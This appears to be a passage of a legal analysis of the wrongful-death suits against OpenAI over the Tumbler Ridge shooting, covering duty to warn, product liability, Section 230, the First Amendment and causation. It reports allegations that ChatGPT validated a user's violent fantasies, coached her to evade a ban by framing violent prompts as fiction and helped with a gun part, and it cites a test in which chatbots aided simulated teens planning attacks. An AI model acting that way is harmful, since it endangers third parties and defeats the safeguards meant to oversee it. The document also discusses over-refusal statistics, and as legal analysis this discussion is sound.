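A victim can be identifiable without being named. Poddar never named Tarasoff, and the Supreme Court of California said that a moment's reflection may sometimes reveal who is in danger. The court went a little further in *Hedlund v. Superior Court* (1983), in which a man threatened a woman and later shot her while her young son sat beside her. It held that the therapists' duty extended to the boy because he would foreseeably be near his mother.

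A threat against a named school would probably be specific enough under these cases, because a school has a list of the people inside it and a principal who can lock the doors. Section 43.92 also refers to "victims" in the plural, and it would be perverse to require a therapist to act on a threat against one pupil but not on a threat against all of them.

However, nothing made public suggests that the shooter named a school on the first account, only the shopping mall that Mother Jones reported. Visitors to a mall are a much less specific group than the people at a school, and those who died in Tumbler Ridge were not among them. *Tarasoff* protects the foreseeable victim of the danger that the therapist recognised, so even if OpenAI had a duty to warn the mall, it is not clear that it owed that duty to these families.

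The plaintiffs could argue that the town was small enough to make its people identifiable. The shooter had told ChatGPT that she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, which has about 2,400 residents. A teenager planning a mass shooting in a town that size has few places to attack, and her school is an obvious one. But the reviewers may not have seen the message about where she lived, and the mall suggested an attack somewhere else. *Thompson* is a further obstacle, because California's supreme court considered even the children in one neighbourhood too large a group, and a town's population is larger.

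Courts in some other states would be more sympathetic to the plaintiffs. In *Lipari v. Sears, Roebuck* (1980), a psychiatric patient had fired a shotgun into a crowded Omaha nightclub. A federal judge in Nebraska held that the hospital treating him could be liable if it should have foreseen a danger to a class of people, even if nobody could have named the victims in advance. Washington's supreme court adopted a similar rule in 2016. Lior notes that some courts use tests based on foreseeability, while others require a closer link to the victim. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that allow it without requiring it, and four that have no such rule.

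The plaintiffs have a better argument than trying to shrink the group of potential victims. They can argue that a victim's identity matters much less when a warning is meant to let the police visit the person making the threat than when it is meant to let the victim hide. OpenAI had an account that could have helped the police find her. Justice Tobriner, who wrote *Tarasoff*, took a related view in his dissent in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. He thought the county should have warned James's mother, who had custody of him and could have watched him without knowing which child he had in mind.

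This makes sense, and it suits a mass shooting far better than the majority's approach, because someone planning to kill strangers may never choose individual victims. But Tobriner was dissenting, and the majority rejected a duty to warn either the police or the mother. Corley cannot adopt his dissent. She could only find that the majority's reasons, which were partly about parole, do not extend to a company like OpenAI.

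### Negligent undertaking

The plaintiffs could avoid the argument about therapists by relying on what OpenAI had chosen to do. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, describes the rule in section 324A, and California courts follow it. Someone who takes on a service for another, and should recognise that it is necessary to protect third people, must perform it with reasonable care. A lifeguard company that a hotel hires to watch its pool cannot answer a drowned child's parents by saying that strangers have no duty to rescue. The careless defendant is liable for physical harm only if at least one of these conditions also holds:

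- its carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- it had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the victims;
- the harm happened because the other party or the victims relied on it.

The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI's monitoring of chats was a safety service, and that the company performed it badly when it decided not to call the police and when it missed the second account.

The extra conditions are harder to meet. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a motorcyclist was hurt at a dangerous junction where a developer had not yet installed required traffic lights. California's supreme court rejected the claim because the delay had not made the junction more dangerous. OpenAI can similarly argue that its silence left Tumbler Ridge in no more danger than if it had never checked its users' chats. The plaintiffs might answer that the ban increased the danger by moving the shooter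 to an account with no history of violations. That argument depends on whether anyone would have kept watching the first account if OpenAI had left it open.

OpenAI does not seem to have taken over anyone else's duty. The RCMP is responsible for public safety in the town, but that does not mean it handed any of this responsibility to OpenAI. *Tarasoff* also shows that even police officers may owe no duty to a particular victim.

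Reliance is no easier to show. In August 2025, two months after the review, OpenAI said publicly that it might refer users to law enforcement if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Nobody could have relied on that statement in June, and there is no sign that police or parents in Tumbler Ridge became less vigilant because of it later. OpenAI also promised very little, saying only that it "may" report imminent threats. A defendant is responsible only for what it undertook to do, so OpenAI could argue that its undertaking never covered threats that were credible but not imminent.

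The worry about discouraging companies from monitoring their users applies here too, and it gives courts a reason to insist on the extra conditions.

### Did OpenAI help create the danger?

The plaintiffs can distinguish their case from most of these precedents. *Brown* and *Thompson* concern defendants who failed to stop someone else from causing harm. When a defendant's own conduct creates a risk, California's ordinary duty of care applies, and the plaintiff does not need to prove a special relationship.

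The risk can involve another person's actions. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The station was liable too, because its contest had encouraged them to hurry. If ChatGPT encouraged the shooter or helped with her gun, as the plaintiffs allege, they can argue that OpenAI similarly contributed to the danger.

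This argument fits ChatGPT's replies better than the decision not to call the police. To connect the two, the plaintiffs could use section 321 of the Restatement, under which someone who realises that their earlier act has created an unreasonable risk must take reasonable care to stop it from causing harm. On this theory, reviewers who saw that ChatGPT had been contributing to the shooter's plans would have had to act. The Supreme Court of California recalled in *Thompson* that it had refused to apply this principle to the police officers in *Tarasoff* because of difficult questions about causation and public policy.

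The dates are also a problem for the plaintiffs. Most of the worst exchanges that have become public, including the advice about avoiding another ban and the help with the gun part, reportedly took place after OpenAI closed the first account, so the company could not have called the police about them in June 2025. The plaintiffs need to show that ChatGPT's earlier replies had already made the shooter more dangerous, and much less of that material is public.

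According to McIntyre, OpenAI also answers this version of the claim by arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots just as it protects books and video games. This defence is relevant when the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT's replies themselves created the danger. It has little to do with a claim that OpenAI should have called the police, since that claim does not penalise anything ChatGPT wrote. The radio station in *Weirum* also invoked the First Amendment and lost, but its broadcasts had urged listeners to hurry to a particular place. That is easier to treat as dangerous conduct than a violent story a user asked for.

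## Was ChatGPT a defective product?

The product claims concern how OpenAI built ChatGPT, not its decision against calling the police. The plaintiffs make three claims of this kind:

- Strict liability for design: ChatGPT's design was defective and caused their harm, however careful OpenAI was.
- Negligent design: a reasonable company that knew what OpenAI knew would have designed ChatGPT differently.
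- Failure to warn: OpenAI knew or could have known of a danger that users or the public would not recognise, and gave no adequate warning.

Negligent design is harder to prove than strict liability, but the claim could survive a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product, because negligence law covers services as well as products. It could also survive a decision to apply British Columbia law, which has no strict product liability.

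### The features the plaintiffs attack

The plaintiffs object that ChatGPT readily discussed violence, validated the user, and kept engaging with the same fantasies for more than a year. Its alleged advice on avoiding a second ban combines all three behaviors. According to ABC News, that advice included presenting violent prompts as fiction.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it. The company admitted that the update had made the model too eager to please, to the point of fuelling users' anger and encouraging impulsive actions. If the plaintiffs are right about the dates, the shooter was already using ChatGPT by then. But an update that lasted a few days cannot explain a year of conversations, and OpenAI can cite the withdrawal as evidence that it fixes such problems.

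OpenAI made a broader admission in August 2025, after the parents of Adam Raine sued. It wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. In its example, ChatGPT gives a helpline number when a user first mentions suicide, but much later gives an answer that breaks the rules. The same could happen with violence. However, the weakness affects long individual conversations, and the shooter's year on ChatGPT may have consisted of many short ones, which could be checked in the full logs.

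### Did OpenAI drop outright refusals in May 2024?

The plaintiffs allege that in May 2024 OpenAI abandoned categorical refusals, under which ChatGPT had to turn down certain subjects whatever the user's reason. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 8 May and released GPT-4o on 13 May.

OpenAI's documents provide some support for the allegation. Its July 2022 guidelines for ChatGPT listed content the model should refuse to produce, including content that promotes or glorifies violence. In the later Model Spec, OpenAI relied more on general principles. It told the model to assume that users had good intentions, and it included no separate rule for violence comparable to the one in the 2022 guidelines.

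But the Model Spec did not permit ChatGPT to help plan a murder. Its rules barred the model from promoting or facilitating illegal activity and, in ordinary use, from producing extreme gore. OpenAI also stated in the document that it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form to train models, although parts came from earlier training guidelines. It is therefore hard to argue that the text published on 8 May determined how a model released five days later behaved.

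OpenAI's account of its training methods suggests that the change came later. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI explained that it had trained earlier models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, and had trained GPT-5 to give safe completions instead. This move away from outright refusals came fifteen months after the date the plaintiffs give. OpenAI's 2024 tests of GPT-4o also measured how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests, which would make little sense if it had stopped refusing.

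One passage in the 2024 document may help the plaintiffs more than the alleged policy change. As an example, OpenAI wrote that the model should refuse a user who asks for shoplifting tips but help a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods. OpenAI recognised that a thief could pretend to be a shopkeeper. It classified this as misuse by a person rather than misbehaviour by the model, and said it could act against the user's account. So OpenAI knew that people would disguise their requests, and it was relying on account bans to deal with them. In the shooter's case, the ban failed, and ChatGPT allegedly taught her how to disguise her requests.

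The plaintiffs also need to show which model generated the replies they quote. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, though paying customers could still choose the older model. If GPT-5 helped the shooter with the gun part in September, a decision about GPT-4o in May 2024 has little to do with that reply.

### What would an ordinary user expect?

California's tests for a defective design come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a construction site when the load shifted. He jumped off, and falling lumber seriously injured him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising legs and a roll bar, among other things. The state's supreme court ruled that a plaintiff can prove a design defective in either of two ways.

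Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Foreseeable use includes some misuse. OpenAI's rules forbid using ChatGPT to plan violence, but the company evidently foresaw that people would try, since it built a system to detect them.

The plaintiffs can argue that nobody expects a chatbot to help a teenager who says she has been banned for violent content to avoid another ban. The shooter may have been pleased with the answer, but the test concerns what ordinary consumers expect.

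OpenAI would probably rely on *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to keep the jury from applying the consumer expectations test. Terri Soule badly injured her ankles when a wheel of her Chevrolet Camaro collapsed into the floor during a collision. California's supreme court held that the test did not apply because drivers do not know from everyday experience how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular crash. The test covers only failures that ordinary users can judge from experience, such as a car exploding while stopped at a traffic light.

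Some of the alleged replies look more like the exploding car, because jurors need no expert to decide whether ChatGPT should coach someone on evading a ban. But they would need expert help to judge how often a language model should refuse ambiguous requests for fiction, and how well it can tell a novelist from a killer. Corley could let them apply the consumer expectations test to the alleged coaching but not to the handling of fiction requests.

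### Risk against benefit

Under *Barker*, a plaintiff can also win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is unusually favourable to plaintiffs, because most American states make the plaintiff prove that the design was not worth the risk.

The jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for consumers. OpenAI would have to defend the specific features the plaintiffs challenge, such as coaching people to disguise violent requests, and could not do so by citing unrelated benefits such as help with homework.

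A jury has to weigh the extremely small chance that any one user will commit a massacre against the small burden that an alternative design would place on a very large number of people. The result depends heavily on which alternative design the jury considers.

The plaintiffs' alternative seems mainly to restore safeguards they say OpenAI gave up. ChatGPT would refuse to talk through violent plans, even when the user calls them fiction, and OpenAI would keep people it had banned for violence from returning.

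A broad version of that rule would harm other users as well as crime writers. Historians and researchers ask how massacres happened, and school staff planning for a lockdown ask how attackers behave. Some people have frightening, unwanted thoughts about hurting others but no intention of acting on them. If ChatGPT refuses to talk to them, they may conclude that they are dangerous and stop looking for help.

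Chatbots have also refused requests that had nothing to do with violence. For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that looked dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard safety instructions, completely refused 38% of them. This shows that training a model to react to alarming words can make it refuse harmless requests. Newer models make this mistake much less often, so the figure is not a guide to what a stricter ChatGPT would do now.

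The plaintiffs can defend a narrower rule. ChatGPT could still write murder mysteries while refusing to explain how to disguise a request or to give practical help with weapons, and it could be more cautious with anyone who reports a ban for violence. These limits would affect very few novelists. The main drawback would be a loss of privacy, because the system would have to store worrying signs from one conversation to the next. But ChatGPT already stores details about users to be more useful to them, so OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that doing so for safety is unacceptable.

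### A test of ten chatbots

An outside test gives some evidence that a safer design was feasible. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN on *Killer Apps* (2026), which compared how ten popular chatbots respond to users who seem to be planning violence. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland. They first showed signs of distress, then brought up past attacks, and finally asked about targets and weapons.

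Eight of the ten chatbots usually helped. Perplexity and Meta AI helped almost every time, and ChatGPT helped in roughly 60% of its replies. In one scenario about school violence, ChatGPT provided maps of a high school. Anthropic's Claude was the only chatbot that reliably tried to talk the user out of it.

The group ran the tests in November and December 2025 and published the results in March 2026, a month after the attack. The results therefore describe ChatGPT roughly as it was in the shooter's last months, after the autumn updates that OpenAI says made it less useful to her. The updates may have reduced the problem but clearly did not end it.

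Claude's results help the plaintiffs because they show that a competitor was selling a chatbot that behaved differently at the time. But the test had no comparison group of harmless users, so it cannot show how many novelists or worried parents Claude would have turned away. It also counted information anyone could find with a search engine, such as a school map. And the test's users made their intentions much more obvious than a person who asks for a short story.

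OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had improved how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress and how it detects repeat offenders, ABC News reported. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars the plaintiffs from using those changes to prove that the old design was defective, because OpenAI made them after the injuries. The rule is meant to keep companies from being afraid to make improvements. It doesn't cover the updates of autumn 2025, which OpenAI made before anyone was hurt. If those updates made ChatGPT safer, as OpenAI argues, the plaintiffs can ask why the company did not make them earlier.

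### Would a warning have helped?

The warning claim is the weakest of the three. In California, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew about or that scientists could have discovered at the time. After its statements in April and August 2025, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that ChatGPT sometimes validated users too much or that its safeguards could weaken. The plaintiffs must also show that a warning would have changed what happened, which is much harder.

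A warning to the shooter would probably have achieved nothing. She knew her requests were violent and broke the rules, because OpenAI had banned her for them. A notice that ChatGPT might reinforce violent ideas could help someone who did not want those ideas reinforced.

A warning to parents is more promising. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, with alerts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, but a parent and a teenager have to link their accounts first. An earlier warning might have led the shooter's mother to look at what her child was doing. This is speculative, and nobody can ask the mother because the shooter killed her. A warning to the general public would have been even less useful, since people in Tumbler Ridge could not have known which ChatGPT user to worry about. The plaintiffs say OpenAI owed the police a warning about this particular user, but that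 is a negligence claim rather than a claim about the product.

### Which defences has OpenAI raised?

OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in the Tumbler Ridge suits. It has made other arguments against product claims in other cases, and will probably use at least some of them here. In the suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, "much less a defective one", and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In the Raine case, it cited Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from suits over what their users post, according to AllMind's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It is not clear from press reports whether its motion before Corley also includes these arguments.

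They matter at this early stage because Corley can decide them without evidence. She cannot weigh risks against benefits on a motion to dismiss.

### Is ChatGPT a product?

Strict liability developed for physical goods such as ladders and cars, and California does not apply it to services. ChatGPT resembles a service because people subscribe to it through a website. But OpenAI also designs it once and supplies it in standard form to millions of people, which is the situation strict liability was meant for.

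In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held under California law that the ideas in a book are not a product. Two people had needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms they had picked. The court reasoned that strict liability for ideas would discourage authors and publishers from sharing them. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. The judges suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might also be a product.

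Both parts of the reasoning in *Winter* apply to ChatGPT, because it is software that produces mostly words. If the plaintiffs complain only about what ChatGPT's words conveyed, OpenAI can compare itself to the publisher of the mushroom book. OpenAI would do better to avoid the comparison with a chart, because people use ChatGPT as a tool, and the shooter allegedly used it to fix a gun part.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged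 defects included a failure to check users' ages. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations ultimately caused the harm, the defects had made those conversations possible.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had used a similar method in 2023, in the lawsuits accusing social media companies of addicting teenagers. She considered separately whether each feature resembled a physical product or the expression of ideas, and let claims over some of them continue. Corley may give her approach more weight because the two judges sit in the same federal district, though neither ruling is binding on Corley.

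Applied to the Tumbler Ridge suits, that method might produce a division like this:

| Feature | Closer to a product or to expression? |
|---|---|
| Letting a banned user open a new account | Product: the claim does not depend on the content of any reply |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Product: it is a function of the software |
| Validating the user | Disputed: it is a trained tendency, but it appears only in words |
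| Writing violent stories | Expression |
| Advice on a gun part | Disputed: the reply is words, but the user treats it as a technical tool |

The plaintiffs' case is harder because their most shocking evidence is ChatGPT's words, not the features that most resemble a product. They can follow *Garcia* and argue that the design made those words possible. But the design makes everything ChatGPT writes possible, so if that argument were enough, the exception for ideas and expressions would disappear.

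Google has raised another objection in a different case, in which a father is suing over his son's suicide. It argues that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026). A design defect is supposed to be present in every copy of a product, but two people who ask a chatbot the same question can get different answers. The plaintiffs can reply that everyone using a given version gets the same model and safeguards, and that unpredictable answers are part of the design. Since January 2026, California has also barred AI developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

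Later rulings have done little to settle the issue. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle *Garcia* in January 2026, so no appeals court will review Conway's decision. In April 2026 a California federal judge let a suit over a murder and suicide continue, but Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) indicates that the ruling was about whether a related state case would resolve the suit. A California state court's order on coordinating several other suits against OpenAI is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the title describes the plaintiffs' claims and does not decide that ChatGPT is a product.

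If Corley decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claim may still continue. In 2023, a California state judge rejected product liability in the social media cases but allowed negligence. With only a negligence claim, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would lose *Barker*'s shift in the burden of proof and would have to show that OpenAI was careless.

### Can people who never used ChatGPT sue?

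The victims were not OpenAI's customers for the purposes of these claims, but that does not prevent them from suing. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a defective car crossed the road and hit another vehicle, killing its driver. California's supreme court allowed that driver's family to sue the manufacturer. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, because bystanders cannot inspect a product or choose a safer one.

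OpenAI can point out that the car in *Elmore* hit the victim, whereas ChatGPT hurt nobody directly. That objection is more about causation than about who may sue. *Elmore* lets the families bring a product claim, but they still have to connect the defect to what the shooter did.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, which is why people generally cannot sue Facebook over a user's post. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the law also blocked a product claim over a mass shooting. The daughter of a pastor murdered at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, argued that Facebook's design had radicalised the gunman. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because her claims depended on Facebook's decisions about how to present other people's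 posts.

ChatGPT writes its own replies, so OpenAI would have to argue that someone else provided them. It could say that the model learned from other people's writing and that the shooter's prompts determined the replies. This argument is not persuasive, because Section 230 does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the content. No website or user had written the alleged advice on avoiding a ban before ChatGPT produced it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that the law would not protect material AI generates. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the politicians who wrote the law, have taken the same view. None of these comments is binding.

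The plaintiffs have another answer in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a Ninth Circuit decision that does bind Corley. Snapchat had a filter that showed how fast a user was moving, and some users believed the app would reward them for going over 100 miles an hour. A car in which one passenger was using the filter hit a tree at high speed, and all three young men inside died. The court let two of the families sue because they were challenging Snap's own design, not anything a user had posted. If Corley sees the Tumbler Ridge product claims the same way, Section 230 would not apply even to the parts that involve the shooter's own messages.

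### The First Amendment

OpenAI has a better chance with a First Amendment defense, because the amendment limits both damages claims and criminal penalties for speech. Character Technologies also used this defense, arguing in January 2025 that the First Amendment "prohibits tort liability against media and technology companies" over allegedly harmful speech, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

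A chatbot has no free-speech rights of its own, but its users have a right to receive information. In *Garcia*, Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, according to the National Law Review. She questioned whether words strung together by a language model count as speech when no person means anything by them. She made that decision early in the case and left room to reconsider it.

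That reasoning is open to question, because people can learn from a text or enjoy it whoever wrote it, and a government could ban chatbots from criticising it if the First Amendment did not cover them at all. Corley could accept that ChatGPT's replies are generally speech and still find that some are unprotected.

The violent stories probably do not amount to incitement. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a group of young people sexually assaulted a nine-year-old girl, allegedly copying a scene from a television film. A California appeals court ruled that the girl could not recover damages unless the film had incited the attack, meaning that it had deliberately urged people towards immediate violence. A story in which the user is the killer is more personal than a television film, but it does not obviously urge the user to do anything.

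Practical help with a crime has less First Amendment protection than advocacy. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed closely. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher, reasoning that detailed instructions for murder were assistance, not just advocacy. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of summary judgment, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI will not concede this, and it is unclear whose intention would count when software wrote the instructions.

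A woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting has told the court there that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's "conduct", according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That argument is strongest for features that don't depend on what ChatGPT wrote. Requiring OpenAI to keep banned users out, for example, would not penalise any opinion or story. A rule against validating a user's feelings would be harder to separate from speech, because a jury would have to read ChatGPT's replies and decide which were too sympathetic.

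## Can OpenAI be liable for a shooting that someone else carried out?

Under California law, a company can be liable for harm that a criminal inflicted if the company's own conduct contributed to it. The plaintiffs must prove that contribution, which lawyers call causation, in addition to showing that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police or that ChatGPT was defective. They argue that a call to the RCMP in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, and that ChatGPT's replies encouraged the shooter or helped her carry it out. A jury could accept either argument and reject the other.

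### The substantial-factor test

California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The state's standard jury instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. It does not have to be the only or main cause. But conduct normally does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it.

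The state's supreme court endorsed this test in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), after a 12-year-old boy drowned on a trip to a lake with another family. The jury found the adults careless but, using an older instruction about "proximate cause", decided they had not caused his death. The court thought the old wording misled jurors into looking for the cause nearest in time and place. Under the newer test, the fact that the shooter's decision came last does not help OpenAI much.

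The plaintiffs still need evidence that the harm would probably not have happened if OpenAI had acted differently. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), men attacked a woman who was delivering a package to a large apartment complex in a high-crime area. She argued that the owners should have had more guards and working gates. California's supreme court ruled against her because nobody had identified the attackers, so she could not show that guards or gates would have stopped them. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs at least know who the attacker was, and police records could show how she responded to earlier interventions.

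If Corley applies British Columbia law, the usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. On most of this evidence, that test would probably lead to the same answer.

### When does a crime break the chain?

A later event can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability if it was independent and unforeseeable enough to count as a "superseding cause." A deliberate crime sometimes qualifies, but not when the risk of that kind of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a security guard who sleeps through a burglary cannot escape liability because the burglar committed the crime.

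*Landeros v. Flood* (1976) helps the plaintiffs because it also concerned a failure to report. A doctor treated an 11-month-old girl for injuries that he allegedly should have recognised as signs of abuse. He sent her home without telling the authorities, and her mother and the mother's partner hurt her again. California's supreme court let the case continue, reasoning that the abusers' crimes did not excuse the doctor if he should have foreseen further abuse. But the girl was his patient, and a statute required doctors to report suspected abuse. OpenAI had no such relationship with the victims, and the plaintiffs have not identified a comparable statute.

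OpenAI would do better to cite *State Department of State Hospitals v. Superior Court* (2015). A sex offender murdered a girl four days after leaving prison. Her sister argued that the department had broken the law by having one expert evaluate him before his release instead of two. California's supreme court rejected the claim without a trial. A second evaluation would have kept him locked up only if both experts had found him dangerous, a prosecutor had then asked for his commitment, and a court had ordered it. The judges thought this left too many separate decisions by other people between the missing evaluation and the murder.

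The June 2025 claim has a similar weakness, since OpenAI could not have arrested anyone or taken away a gun. However, the police can visit a house without waiting for two experts, a prosecutor and a jury to agree. An important question for both sides is therefore how many official decisions would have been needed, after a call to the police, to make the town safer.

### Would a call to the RCMP have prevented the attack?

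A call in June 2025 would have prevented the attack only if all of the following had happened:

1. The police acted on the report.
2. They found legal grounds to intervene.
3. The intervention took away the shooter's weapons, or changed her mind.
4. The effect lasted eight months.

Prevention can be unlikely even when each of these steps is likely. If each had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41%. That is too low for the plaintiffs, who would need about 84% for each step. These percentages are only illustrative. There was also more than one way to prevent the attack. For example, a police visit could have led the shooter's mother to move the guns even if the officers didn't take them. A jury would have to consider all of these possibilities together.

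The first step looks fairly likely. OpenAI found the second account after police published the shooter's name, so its records probably contained enough to identify her. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was 'obsessed' with guns* reports that local officers already knew her name. Police had gone to the family home several times over concerns about her mental health, according to Unpublished's *Why were seized firearms returned to home of Tumbler Ridge mass shooter* (2026). In such a small town, a report that named her would have reached officers who could connect it to that history.

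Police sometimes mishandle such reports, though. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI that a young man in Florida had guns and might attack a school. The FBI never passed the warning to its Miami office, and less than six weeks later he killed 17 people at his former high school in Parkland.

The second step depends on what OpenAI would have sent. A user who describes a massacre to a chatbot has not necessarily threatened anyone, and the shooter could have told officers that she was writing stories. But Canadian police can intervene even if no one has committed a crime. British Columbia's Mental Health Act lets an officer take someone to a doctor if the person appears to have a mental disorder and is acting in a way likely to endanger themselves or others. The officer can rely partly on information from other people. Canada's Criminal Code also allows police to seize weapons from a person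 who cannot safely have them, and the country has "red flag" laws that allow the removal of guns over mental health concerns (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

According to Unpublished, police had apprehended the shooter several times under the Mental Health Act before the attack. CJDC-TV's *Why were confiscated guns returned to home of suspect before Tumbler Ridge* mentions a single detention. Both could be right, because police take an apprehended person to a doctor, who may decide not to keep them in hospital. Little is public about what treatment she received. In a search-warrant application after the attack, an RCMP constable wrote that she "had mental health problems and was fascinated by firearms", according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026).

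This history makes the second step more likely. An officer who received the chats would have been dealing with a teenager who had known mental health problems, a known interest in guns, and guns at home.

### Which guns could the police have removed?

About two years before the attack, police seized firearms from the house under the Criminal Code. The lawful owner later asked for the guns and got them back, the RCMP said in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge school shooting suspect was 'hunting,' RCMP says* (2026).

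The owner's identity is not public. The shooter's gun licence expired in 2024, while her mother's was valid. But British Columbia's chief provincial judge found no formal written application by the mother at the two local court registries, according to paNOW's *Guns in photo posted by Tumbler Ridge shooter's mother were legal, expert* (2026). In August 2024, the mother posted a photo of a cabinet holding five rifles, two shotguns and a handgun. A retired RCMP weapons officer told The Canadian Press that all of them appeared to have been legal at the time, although the government banned one of the rifles that December.

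The timing of the shooter's access to the guns could help the plaintiffs. Investigators alleged in an FBI complaint filed in October 2026 that she took guns and ammunition from the family safe six months before the attack, according to *New details in Tumbler Ridge mass shooting fuel calls to ban SKS* (Trinh, 2026). That would be about August 2025, two months after OpenAI's decision. If so, those guns were still in the safe in June, and officers could have taken them or persuaded her mother to store them elsewhere.

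It is less clear whether she used those guns. The RCMP said in February that it did not know where the main weapon at the school came from and had never seized it. It had never seized the shotgun from the house either. If the main weapon came from outside the family, emptying the safe in June might not have stopped her from getting it.

But the FBI complaint includes messages in which the shooter planned to use an SKS, a semi-automatic rifle, that police had confiscated and returned, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026). In December 2025 she complained that the police had knocked its sight out of alignment. The RCMP found two guns at the school, and its denial covers only the main one. The SKS could have been the other gun, or she could have left it at home. The RCMP has not said what kinds of guns she used.

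The fourth step is also in doubt because the authorities had once known enough to remove guns from this house, and later returned them. A Canadian court can ban someone from having weapons for up to five years, and can restrict how other people in the household keep theirs. A report about mass killings would have been a better reason for such an order than whatever led to the earlier seizure, which police have not described in detail. But an officer might have taken the guns in June and had to return them by the autumn.

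The RCMP's files on the earlier visits would help show what its officers would have done with a report, so OpenAI is right that important evidence on causation is in British Columbia.

The closest comparison may be *Holcombe v. United States*, a case over the 2017 murder of worshippers at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. The gunman had been convicted of domestic violence while in the US Air Force, which should have prevented licensed dealers from selling him a gun, but the Air Force had failed to report the conviction to the FBI. In 2021 a federal judge found the government 60% responsible for the harm, rejecting its argument that the gunman would have carried out the attack anyway. The judge applied Texas law, but the reasoning suggests that failing to report someone can help cause a mass shooting even when the gunman was determined.

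However, the missing report in *Holcombe* would have had a more predictable effect, because a dealer who ran a background check would have had to refuse the sale. A report about the Tumbler Ridge shooter would have left the police to decide what to do. The plaintiffs' account is plausible, mainly because officers knew her and her family kept guns at home. But the public evidence does not yet show that a report would more likely than not have prevented the attack. The plaintiffs may find it easier to survive the motion to dismiss than to persuade a jury.

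### Did ChatGPT's replies contribute?

The plaintiffs' second account depends on whether the conversations made the shooter more willing or better able to kill, not on what the police would have done.

Her willingness is difficult to trace to ChatGPT. The earlier police visits and the gun seizure suggest that at least some of her problems began before the conversations in the lawsuit. The claim could still succeed, because ChatGPT could be a substantial factor if it made an existing problem worse. The plaintiffs could ask psychologists to compare what she wrote at different times and look for signs that her fantasies became more concrete after ChatGPT validated them. OpenAI's experts would presumably reply that a person already moving towards violence would seek out such conversations.

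The shooter also found encouragement outside ChatGPT. She used Grok, and OpenAI says she used ChatGPT much less after its autumn updates. The RCMP redacted its entire seven-page account of her social media activity before the documents became public.

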